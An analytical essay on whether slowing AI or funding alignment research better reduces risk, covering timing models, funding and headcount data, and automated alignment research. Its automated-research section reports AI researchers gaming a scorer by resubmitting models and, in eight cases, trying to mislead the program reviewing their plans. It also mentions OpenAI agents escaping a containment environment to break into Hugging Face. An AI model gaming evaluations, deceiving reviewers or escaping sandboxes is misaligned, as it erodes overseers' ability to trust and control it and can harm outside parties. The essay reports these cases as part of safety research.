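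Capability research has serial parts too. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers what happens once AI systems do the research and a company can run as many simulated researchers as its chips allow. Technology takes off quickly, more slowly, or not at all, depending on how tightly serial steps limit progress. Epoch AI adds that AI systems may develop good research judgement much faster than people do, which would relax the limit. If so, 25 years of serial alignment work might take less than 25 calendar years, but capability research would speed up too.

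### How many researchers a year is worth

The 2024 post turns the comparison between time and people into a formula, which its authors call a spherical-cow approximation. If T is the time available and N the number of trained experts working on alignment, then

progress = T × N^a

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well researchers stack. If a were 1, doubling the researchers would double progress. If it were 0, extra researchers would add nothing. The authors use a value of 1/2, so twice as much time gives twice as much progress, but twice as many researchers give only 1.41 times as much.

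A delay also gives new people time to train. If a slowdown doubles the time before superintelligence and the field doubles in size as a result, progress is 2 × 1.41, or 2.83 times what it would have been. To match this without any extra time, funders would need eight times as many researchers, because the square root of eight is 2.83. In general they would have to multiply the field by 2^((1+a)/a), which depends heavily on a:

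| Value of a | Progress if time and field both double | Growth in the field needed to match it without extra time | Growth needed if the delay doubles only the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.4 times | 32 times | 16 times |
| 1/2 | 2.8 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 3/4 | 3.4 times | about 5 times | about 2.5 times |

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* then compares the costs, using its authors' own guesses from 2024. They put spending on AI safety at up to $0.2 billion a year, so eight times as much would be $1.6 billion. They thought that doubling the time would mean delaying the big technology companies by ten years, which would cost those companies about $5,000 billion in expected value. The extra research would cost $14 billion over ten years, less than a three-hundredth as much. So although the paper treats time as more valuable than researchers,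 it treats money for researchers as much easier to ask for. The authors didn't think $1.6 billion a year was an impossible request when American military spending was $800 billion a year.

This is probably the best numerical case for the LessWrong commenter's position, but it leaves out several things. Part of the delay's benefit comes from a larger field, and somebody has to pay the additional researchers. Without that benefit, as the last column of the table shows, funding alone would need half as many researchers when a is 1/2. In delay's favor, eight times the budget buys eight times the researchers only if each new one costs no more than the last and does equally good work, which is doubtful in a small field whose experts take years to train. The value of a is also a guess. At 1/4, matching the delay would take $6.4 billion a year at the assumed prices, and if some essential part of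 the work is strictly serial, no budget would match it.

The fuller version of the formula includes a term for how productive alignment work is at a given level of AI capability. The authors expect this productivity to rise as AI improves. They also think a slowdown might hold capabilities back more near its beginning than near its end. In that case, researchers would spend much of the added time studying weaker systems, where their work is less productive, and the gain would be less than 2.83.

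### One person's choice

Someone who could either do safety research or work for a slowdown faces the same comparison on a smaller scale. Suppose dangerous AI is n years away and this person is a researcher of average ability. Doing safety research adds n years of work. Delaying AI by m years instead gives each of p safety researchers another m years, which adds m × p years of work. The delay is worth more if m × p is greater than n.

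*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives an older count of about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine-learning capabilities. With 300 researchers and ten years to go, a delay of a thirtieth of a year, or about 12 days, would add as much alignment work as one more researcher working for all ten years. A one-in-30 chance of a one-year pause would add the same amount on average.

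Hardly anybody can delay AI by 12 days. Suppose one of those 100,000 capability researchers resigns for the whole ten years and nobody takes the job. If all of them contribute equally, AI arrives about 53 minutes later. That gives 300 alignment researchers a combined 11 days of extra work, whereas the person who resigned could have done ten years of safety research instead. For people with influence over many others, such as legislators, heads of laboratories and perhaps a few campaigners, the rule therefore favours slowing AI. For an ordinary engineer, it strongly favours moving to safety research, as the commenter wanted.

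The rule ignores diminishing returns to adding researchers. With a at 1/2, one more researcher adds half as much as the average one, so the break-even delay falls to six days. The rule also treats everyone as average, although a brilliant theorist may be worth fifty ordinary ones and a clumsy campaigner may do harm. And it assumes that all 300 people would spend the extra time on the problem that matters. According to *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety, almost nobody in the field works directly on aligning superintelligence. If only 30 of the 300 did, the break-even delay would be four months.

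Capability researchers outnumber alignment researchers by more than 300 to one, which makes any given delay harder to bring about. The estimate of m already includes this difficulty, so counting it again as a separate objection to slowing would be a mistake.

### When another month of waiting lowers total risk

Delaying superintelligence prolongs people's exposure to other dangers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which add up for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which come with a transition, however long it takes. Nuclear war is a state risk because every year in which countries have nuclear weapons carries some chance of it. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk. A delay reduces that risk if safety research continues, but it also postpones the protection that the system might provide against many state risks if the transition goes well.

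Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, worked out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let r be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people deploy it today, and h the chance each year that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting improves the odds of survival as long as

(yearly fall in r) ÷ (1 − r) is greater than h.

The division by 1 − r is there because another disaster only matters in the cases where the AI would have turned out well.

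In Binder's example, research reduces r by 10 per cent of its current value each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. If r is 20 per cent, waiting another month lowers it by about 0.17 percentage points and adds less than 0.01 points of background risk, so people should wait. The advantage of waiting shrinks as r falls and disappears when r reaches about 1 per cent, which would take about 30 years from 20 per cent.

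The same formula shows how premise 3 matters. If nobody does any safety research, r doesn't fall, and every month of waiting makes things worse. If funders could double the rate of progress to 20 per cent a year, the best delay would shrink to under 19 years and the remaining risk would halve. Faster progress shortens the best delay, but doesn't reduce it to zero unless r is already very low.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated how much risk a delay would remove and how much it would add. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve, so each year of work would remove about one percentage point. For other dangers, he used estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord gave nuclear war, climate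 change and other environmental damage each about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century, and natural disasters a much smaller one. Together these risks come to 0.003 per cent a year, roughly a three-hundredth of what a year of alignment work would remove. McAleese calculated that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

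There are other dangers too. Ord gave engineered pandemics a one-in-30 chance of causing such a catastrophe this century, and he gave technologies nobody has foreseen a similar chance. McAleese added up these step risks and reached about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. Some people conclude that AI should come first, so that an aligned superintelligence can help with the rest. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far below the one point that McAleese guessed a year of alignment research would remove. However, he claimed only that his guess was within a factor of ten. If a year of research removes a tenth of a point, the benefit of waiting a year nearly equals the added risk. His figures support a delay of years or decades fairly well, but not a delay of centuries.

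McAleese had reservations about recommending a slowdown. He wanted actions that would help in almost any scenario, and he thought safety research qualified but slowing AI did not, since a slowdown could backfire. His view is close to the commenter's, but he held it because he was uncertain, not because he thought delay was useless.

### What waiting costs people now alive

Waiting looks much worse when deaths from disease and old age are counted. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He asks how long people should wait to maximize the life expectancy of those already alive, which is a different aim from minimizing AI risk and gives a different answer.

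In his basic model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which he represents as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone dies. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy even at a 97 per cent risk of extinction, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40.

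Once waiting is possible and safety research continues, the answer becomes less extreme. People should wait as long as the risk is above

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + s)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m1 the rate after it, and s the rate at which research reduces the risk. With risk falling by 10 per cent a year, this comes to about 19 per cent. Bostrom's formula is almost the same as the one Binder's model leads to. The gap between 19 per cent and 1 per cent comes almost entirely from what each treats as the price of a year, which is a 2.5 per cent chance of dying for Bostrom and a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction for Binder.

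These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

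The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay is usually under ten years, but few people who put the risk at 20 per cent or more would find it best to launch immediately unless they also thought safety research was making very little progress.

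The 2.5 per cent death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. The model's rate is more than three times as high because it spreads each person's chance of dying evenly over their remaining years, whereas most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using 0.76 per cent lowers the risk at which people should stop waiting from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. That threshold would rise as today's population aged, but for a delay of a few years it is closer to 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people should then wait years rather than eight months.

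The results also depend heavily on assumptions about value. With a 50 per cent initial risk and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

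*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* did not persuade the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, so Bostrom's appeal to the interests of older people hasn't reassured him. In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it as a general endorsement of speed even though it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he regarded the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but one worth analysing separately.

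Counting future generations can change the answer, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a ten-year delay would only postpone them. Even a small reduction in risk could therefore justify a long delay. Bostrom himself made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* in 2003.

### Delay now or delay later

Safety researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most, so they work on weaker models and hope the results carry over. If AI development pauses at a primitive stage, they may spend the extra years on methods that don't apply to later systems. This is a serious objection to slowing early, and Bostrom built it into a second version of his model. In one of his scenarios, research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year before human-level AI exists. Once it exists, researchers can experiment on the real system and use it as an assistant, so the risk falls at a rate of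 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent for another year, and much more slowly after that.

On these figures, the first 16 months after the system exists cut the risk by nearly half, a reduction that would take more than 12 years at the earlier rate. It follows that people should often hurry to build human-level AI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends on the rates, which he chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has measured how much faster safety research goes once the dangerous system exists.

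A commenter under *A note about differential technological development* also thought the late period mattered most, specifically the time between understanding roughly how human-level AI will work and having a strong superintelligence. The commenter thought each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Public opinion is another reason to save a pause for later. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord expects agreement between the United States and China to become easier as systems improve, because people will be able to see the danger in what existing AI does instead of having to extrapolate. Bostrom also warns that an early pause that seems pointless in hindsight could make people less willing to pause again.

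Serial research, however, has to start early. A 25-year project does not fit into a 16-month pause, however good the models are by then. A late pause also relies on a developer being able to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Bostrom says that no developer is clearly ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months, so a leader that stopped alone could not stop for long. Ord's hope depends on gradual progress. If AI starts improving itself and progress suddenly accelerates, the leading company could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals, and there might be little time between the first obvious danger and the last chance to act.

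The objection about weak models was strongest in 2022, when any pause would have been early, but it has since lost force. The testers who couldn't tell whether OpenAI's Astra was safe had access to a frontier system but lacked the methods to judge it, so at least some safety research needs more time and ideas rather than more capable models. And if the companies are right that they are close to automating AI research, a pause today might already be late.

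### Overhang

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to Grace's case for slowing AI because he thought a slowdown would create an overhang. An overhang is unused potential, such as chips or algorithms, that builds up during a pause and allows a jump when it ends. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for three years, and each year better chips and algorithms double what a given budget can achieve. When the cap comes off, the next training run can be eight times as powerful as the last one. Without the cap, developers would have reached that level in three steps, and researchers and the public would have had some experience of each. Shah thought a larger overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

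In this example, the pause still gives safety researchers up to three extra years despite the jump, because developers reach the higher level no sooner than they would have without the cap. But researchers lose the chance to study the two systems in between. That matters a lot if most of what they need to know appears only in more capable models, and much less if the main obstacle is slow theoretical work.

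The overhang might also be smaller than the example suggests. Companies design AI chips and search for better algorithms largely because they expect to use them in large training runs, and a cap would reduce that incentive. Researchers also discover some improvements only by training large models. But chips for ordinary AI services would keep improving, so a cap on training alone would leave some overhang.

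McAleese was more worried about who could use the cheaper hardware. After a long pause, many small teams might be able to afford a frontier system, and they would be harder to inspect and less likely to have safety staff. At the extreme, somebody could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. McAleese proposed slowing hardware progress as well, which would delay the date when someone could first build a dangerous system, without increasing the number of people who could.

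Governments could also reduce the jump by raising the cap in stages, so that developers pass through the intermediate levels after the pause, with time for tests at each. The objection is therefore strongest against a cap on training runs that ends on a fixed date, and much weaker against one that comes with limits on chips and a gradual exit. However, developers would have a strong reason to oppose a gradual exit, because each would want to be first to use what had accumulated during the pause.

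## What money and new researchers buy

If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, quadrupling the number of researchers produces as much progress as doubling the available time. This supports premise 4 only if more money reliably leads to more researchers, and more researchers reliably lead to more useful findings.

### How much money and how many people

Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, a figure cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Donations have grown a great deal since. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for people who seek or give grants, reports that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is more than doubling its safety grants in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI risk in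 2025 and about $177 million in the first half of 2026. That six-month total is nearly as much as the $200 million a year that the 2024 forum post on funding and regulation gave as its upper figure for the whole field.

It is harder to tell how much other funders spend on safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, but that includes money for life sciences and economic projects. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, plans to give up to $100 million, some of which may go to animal welfare and other causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it to AI projects, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Its founder, Jaan Tallinn, wants some of the money to support speed limits and off-switches for AI, so part of what people count as safety funding pays for the slowing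 that the LessWrong commenter opposed.

These figures cover private donors but not governments or AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Some of the money appears twice because funders give to one another.

Capability spending is hundreds or thousands of times larger than safety spending. One rough estimate, from before this year's jump in donations, put capability spending at $200 billion and safety spending at $0.1 billion. If safety spending has since reached $1 billion and capability spending hasn't grown, the ratio is still 200 to one. Much of the capability spending pays for data centres that also serve customers, so not all of it funds research.

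Headcount estimates are rougher than budget estimates. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. A reader objected that he had counted Google DeepMind's safety staff but not those of Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, so the technical figure is probably too low. It can't be low by much if Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, is right that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. On McAleese's figures, technical safety staff grew by about 26 per cent a year, while OpenAI alone grew from about 300 to about 3,000 employees in roughly four years, although many of them don't do research.

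Publications have grown much faster than staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of this year's conferences still to come. An older Georgetown University count put safety at 2 per cent of all AI research, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. That count covered far more than three conferences, so the two figures can't be combined to show a trend.

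Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the compilers could retrieve had a detectable link to a safety organization or funder. The search missed some links, but most of the growth clearly came from researchers without funding from safety donors. This suggests that the field can draw in outsiders, and it is some evidence against the view that donations are the main way to do so.

The topics outsiders study also matter. Since 2019 the conferences have accepted 657 papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), 164 on scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check), and nine on control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals). The control figure is an undercount because much of that work appears outside conferences. The compilers had no measure of how much any paper reduced the risk of catastrophe, and they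 concluded that funders should now care more about the quality and relevance of research than about increasing the number of papers.

### From a grant to a safer system

Before a grant can reduce AI risk, it has to pay for a research post, and someone able has to fill the post, learn the field and discover something useful. Developers then have to use the discovery. Money is the main shortage only at the first step. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 with just over $10 million, received more than 100 proposals in its second round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Not all of them can have been good, but a larger fund could have paid for more of them at once.

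Newcomers then need someone to teach them. Company researchers already do a lot of this. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The company led 42 of those, and its staff often advised or co-wrote the rest. Suppose 100 experienced researchers can each take on two newcomers a year. A donor who pays for 1,000 places would get 200 newcomers with proper supervision and 800 who mostly teach themselves. More money doesn't produce more mentors until some of the newcomers become experienced, which takes years.

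New researchers probably take longer to learn which problems are worth working on than to learn the techniques. They usually develop that judgement by trying things and seeing whether they work. In alignment, they can't yet get the most important of these results, because nobody has built the superhuman systems the methods are meant for.

Researchers also need computing power and access to the best models, and a donor can buy only the computing power. Most of the experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used small models that anyone can download, with about half an hour of training on a single high-end chip, which a university could also do. But the most realistic test required an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic could provide.

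Donors also can't control whether companies adopt safer methods. Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because meeting the standards for risks such as nuclear reactors would mean making their systems millions of times safer. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him alongside researchers who have become far less worried. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit a safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

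Extra money buys little if Garriga-Alonso is right that the necessary work will get done anyway, or if the problem is too hard to solve in time on any plausible budget. Money matters most if the problem is difficult but tractable, which is roughly what Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organization, believes. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that a serious effort could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent. However, that effort includes international coordination as well as large investments in safety, so his estimate supports funding only as part of a broader plan.

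### What economists found about buying research

Economists who have studied large increases in research budgets in other fields generally found that some of the money went to things other than research.

One reason is that scientists take years to train. When a government suddenly funds more research, the number of scientists hardly changes at first, so employers bid up their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared American wage data with federal research spending and found that pay rose significantly with spending, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. Postrel points out in *Rerouting the pork barrel* that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such rise. That makes it more likely that the research money caused the increase, rather than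 a general rise in engineers' pay. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. At that rate, an estimate of 100 extra projects would mean a true number between 67 and 77.

Suppose funders employ 500 safety researchers at $200,000 each and then double their budget to $200 million. At the old salary, they could employ 1,000. If competition pushes pay up to $250,000, they could employ only 800, and by the square-root rule, progress would rise by 26 per cent instead of 41.

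Goolsbee also argued that public money crowds out private invention, because firms that receive none of it have to pay their scientists more. Safety budgets are far too small to slow AI capability research in this way by raising engineers' salaries. The AI companies set those salaries, and safety funders have to come close to matching them or find people who will accept less.

The supply of safety researchers may be more flexible than the supply of physicists was, because perhaps 100,000 people already work on machine learning and some could switch. Kyle Myers studied the cost of switching using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes invites proposals on a particular topic. Scientists can adjust their plans to compete for the money. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits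 on the agency's budget, so later differences in their work were probably due to the grant (LSE, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019). Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted.

Myers found that getting scientists to change direction is expensive. In a 2018 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. At that price, moving 300 scientists would cost an extra $300 million a year, and going from computer vision to alignment may be a bigger change than the one he priced. But biomedical scientists with their own laboratories have a lot to lose by changing topic, and a young programmer should be much cheaper to attract.

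The effect of a grant also faded after four or five years, which matters a great deal for a serial project that takes 25 years but hardly at all if dangerous AI is less than five years away. But the published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants seemed to be more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost. So a well-aimed call for alignment proposals might be worth funding even if it is expensive.

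The best-known warning against sudden funding increases comes from the same agency, the NIH. According to *Doubling down*, its budget grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion between 1998 and 2003, or about 14 per cent a year, and then levelled off. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used this history to judge a proposal to double funding for physics and engineering. They found that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused substantial adjustment problems in the market for research and did nothing about the poor career prospects that put young people off science. During the boom, institutions had expanded and hired many young researchers, who then needed their own grants when the growth was over. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* adds that the doubling did not seem to produce a dramatic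 increase in high-quality research. This finding is weaker because nobody knows what the scientists would have produced with a smaller budget.

Freeman and Van Reenen concluded, according to the innovation-policy group SSTI, that rapid funding increases work substantially less well than steady, long-term ones. By that standard, the present growth in safety funding looks risky. Coefficient Giving is doing in one year what took the NIH five, and Macroscopic is more than tripling its donations. The money also depends on a few people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the big donors other than the OpenAI Foundation have been giving for a long time, and that AI's new prominence has brought in few others. If one of those fortunes shrank, hundreds of recently hired researchers could lose their jobs.

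However, funders who expect dangerous AI within a few years don't have time to wait for steady growth, and may reasonably accept some waste. They would also have less reason to follow another of Freeman and Van Reenen's recommendations, to favour younger researchers because doing research trains them and they have more years left to use the training. If only five years remain, an experienced researcher who can start immediately is worth more.

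### Engineers from other fields

The commenter wanted to recruit technical people from other branches of engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, appealed to a narrower group. OpenAI called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch. That leaves out most engineers, but a good deal of safety work isn't alignment and may be open to them.

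Security is the clearest example of expertise that transfers to AI safety. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they escaped an environment meant to contain them, and security engineers routinely build secure environments. Testing skills also transfer well, because knowledge of the danger being tested can be as useful as knowledge of AI. The AI Safety Fund gave one grant to computer scientists at the University of Illinois to study the cyber risks of AI agents, and another to SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to test whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.

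Researchers also need people to build the systems that run their experiments. Chen and colleagues needed software that could train and score well over a thousand versions of a model while keeping the test questions hidden. A programmer who has run large systems for a bank could help build such software after a few weeks of preparation.

Formal verification applies only partly to AI safety. Engineers who design chips or aircraft controls use it to prove mathematically that a system meets an exact specification. They could also use it on the software that limits what an AI agent can reach, but not yet on the most important properties of the model itself, because nobody knows how to write "never deceives its users" as an exact specification, and today's models are far too large for existing proof methods.

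Long training matters most for questions that have no agreed method, such as how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors or what would count as evidence that it is honest. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models aren't really superhuman. Newcomers might do better on these questions than one would expect. Azoulay and colleagues found that after star scientists in biology died, outsiders entered their subfields with unusually successful papers, but biology had established experiments for checking whether the outsiders were right.

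The commenter's plan is therefore quite strong for safety research overall. Engineers can make near-term systems safer and take over testing and infrastructure, which frees specialists to work on harder questions. The plan is much weaker for alignment of superhuman systems, because that work is short of good ideas and ways to check them.

### Training programmes and public funders

Several organizations train people from outside the field as safety researchers. The best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* ranks MATS first among organizations by number of papers, with 48, ahead of Google DeepMind. However, the counting rule favours MATS, because a training programme gets credit even if it appears only in a paper's acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only if its own staff led the work.

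MATS has also reported that roughly four in five of its alumni work in AI safety. This figure comes from the programme's own tracking, and many of those alumni would have entered the field anyway, because people who get into a competitive safety programme already badly want to work on safety. A fairer test would use the idea behind Myers's study and compare applicants who narrowly got a place with applicants who narrowly missed one. If nearly as many of those who missed out ended up in the field, the programme's main benefit would be speed or better training, and the number of alumni would overstate its effect.

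Chen Yueh-Han's study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, which supplied a paid position, experienced co-workers and access to an unreleased model. Few donors outside the company could have arranged all three.

For the same reason, public funders have begun to offer more than money. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, and offers researchers computing power and advice from its staff as well as grants. This is a sensible response to the shortages of mentors and equipment, but the projects are too recent to judge the scheme by its findings. For now, the figures funders can publish mostly count applications, grants and people, all of which can grow even if risk does not fall.

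### Research done by AI systems

Automated safety research, in which AI systems do most of the work, could get around the shortage of trained people. Chen and colleagues tested it on ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and being tricked into helping with something harmful.

For each failure, AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a way of training the flawed model, wrote it up, trained the model and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It could read what the other four had tried and build on it. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was

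(trained model's result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

so a model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives zero if any one of them fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Improvements developed on a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so people still had to choose and build a varied set of tests.

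Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while the humans earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted 30 ideas, about four for each failure, and could not revise them after seeing results. The automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities, which suggests that the task suits trial and error much better than forethought. The study shows that cheap, repeated trial and error can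 beat a thoughtful first guess, but not that the systems have better research judgement, although giving them a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

In the most realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65 per cent in about 60 hours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Other developers could easily adopt a method that needs so little data if it still works after the further training that a finished product goes through, but nobody has tested whether it does.

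Monitors caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases the system resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these methods were included in the reported results. However, the systems were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

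This was also an easy kind of safety research because it had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, considers tasks where people can't readily tell good work from bad. It sets aside the possibility that the AI systems sabotage the research or find no solution. Even then, the research could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither humans nor AI systems notice. Developers would go ahead with the next system, wrongly confident that they had aligned it. An obvious failure would be safer because they would know to stop. More money makes this problem worse if it produces more research than competent people can check.

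Another objection is that automation will speed up capability research first. An engineer who wants a model to write better code can score it automatically within minutes. Some alignment failures appear only rarely, and only after an AI agent has worked for days, so researchers can run fewer experiments. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their own software would become an automated capability researcher if someone replaced its safety benchmarks with coding benchmarks.

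Suppose dangerous AI is five years of work away and the necessary safety research needs four. At today's speed, the safety research finishes a year early. If automation makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in six months and the safety research takes 16 months, so it finishes ten months late. These speeds are invented for illustration. Automation helps premise 4 only if safety research gains about as much from it as capability research does.

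### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company could offset the advantage of capability research by giving safety a large share of its chips. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the chips mattered even more than they would for an ordinary research team.

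Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people who knew its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never came close to getting 20 per cent and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team published a study of whether a weaker AI model can control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

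However, OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it was still keeping the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. The announcement does say that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also presented the new team as the company's main research bet, so it is hard to see why managers would refuse the team chips if they intended to keep the promise. The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet be certain that OpenAI has broken the literal commitment.

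Even taken literally, the commitment was smaller than it sounded. It applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and Kahn reports that the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. If the company's computing power has grown tenfold since then, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2 per cent of today's total, and 5 per cent would be half a per cent.

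By the time the team closed, OpenAI had lost at least six other safety researchers in a few months. Sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, and he had stopped working at the company after voting to remove Altman in November 2023. The team had money, well-known leaders and a public promise, but still lost the competition for chips inside the company. Outside donors can't fix that by giving more. They could rent chips for their own researchers, but not on the scale of a frontier company, and those researchers would still lack access to its unreleased models. An enforceable minimum share of chips for safety would help, but somebody would have to impose it on the companies.

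## Whether safety research can raise the risk

Some people who work on AI safety think certain kinds of safety research can make a catastrophe more likely, by making AI systems more capable or by changing how developers, governments and the public behave. The LessWrong commenter assumes instead that the worst a safety grant can do is lead to no discovery, which would waste money but leave the risk unchanged.

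### Safety work that makes AI more useful

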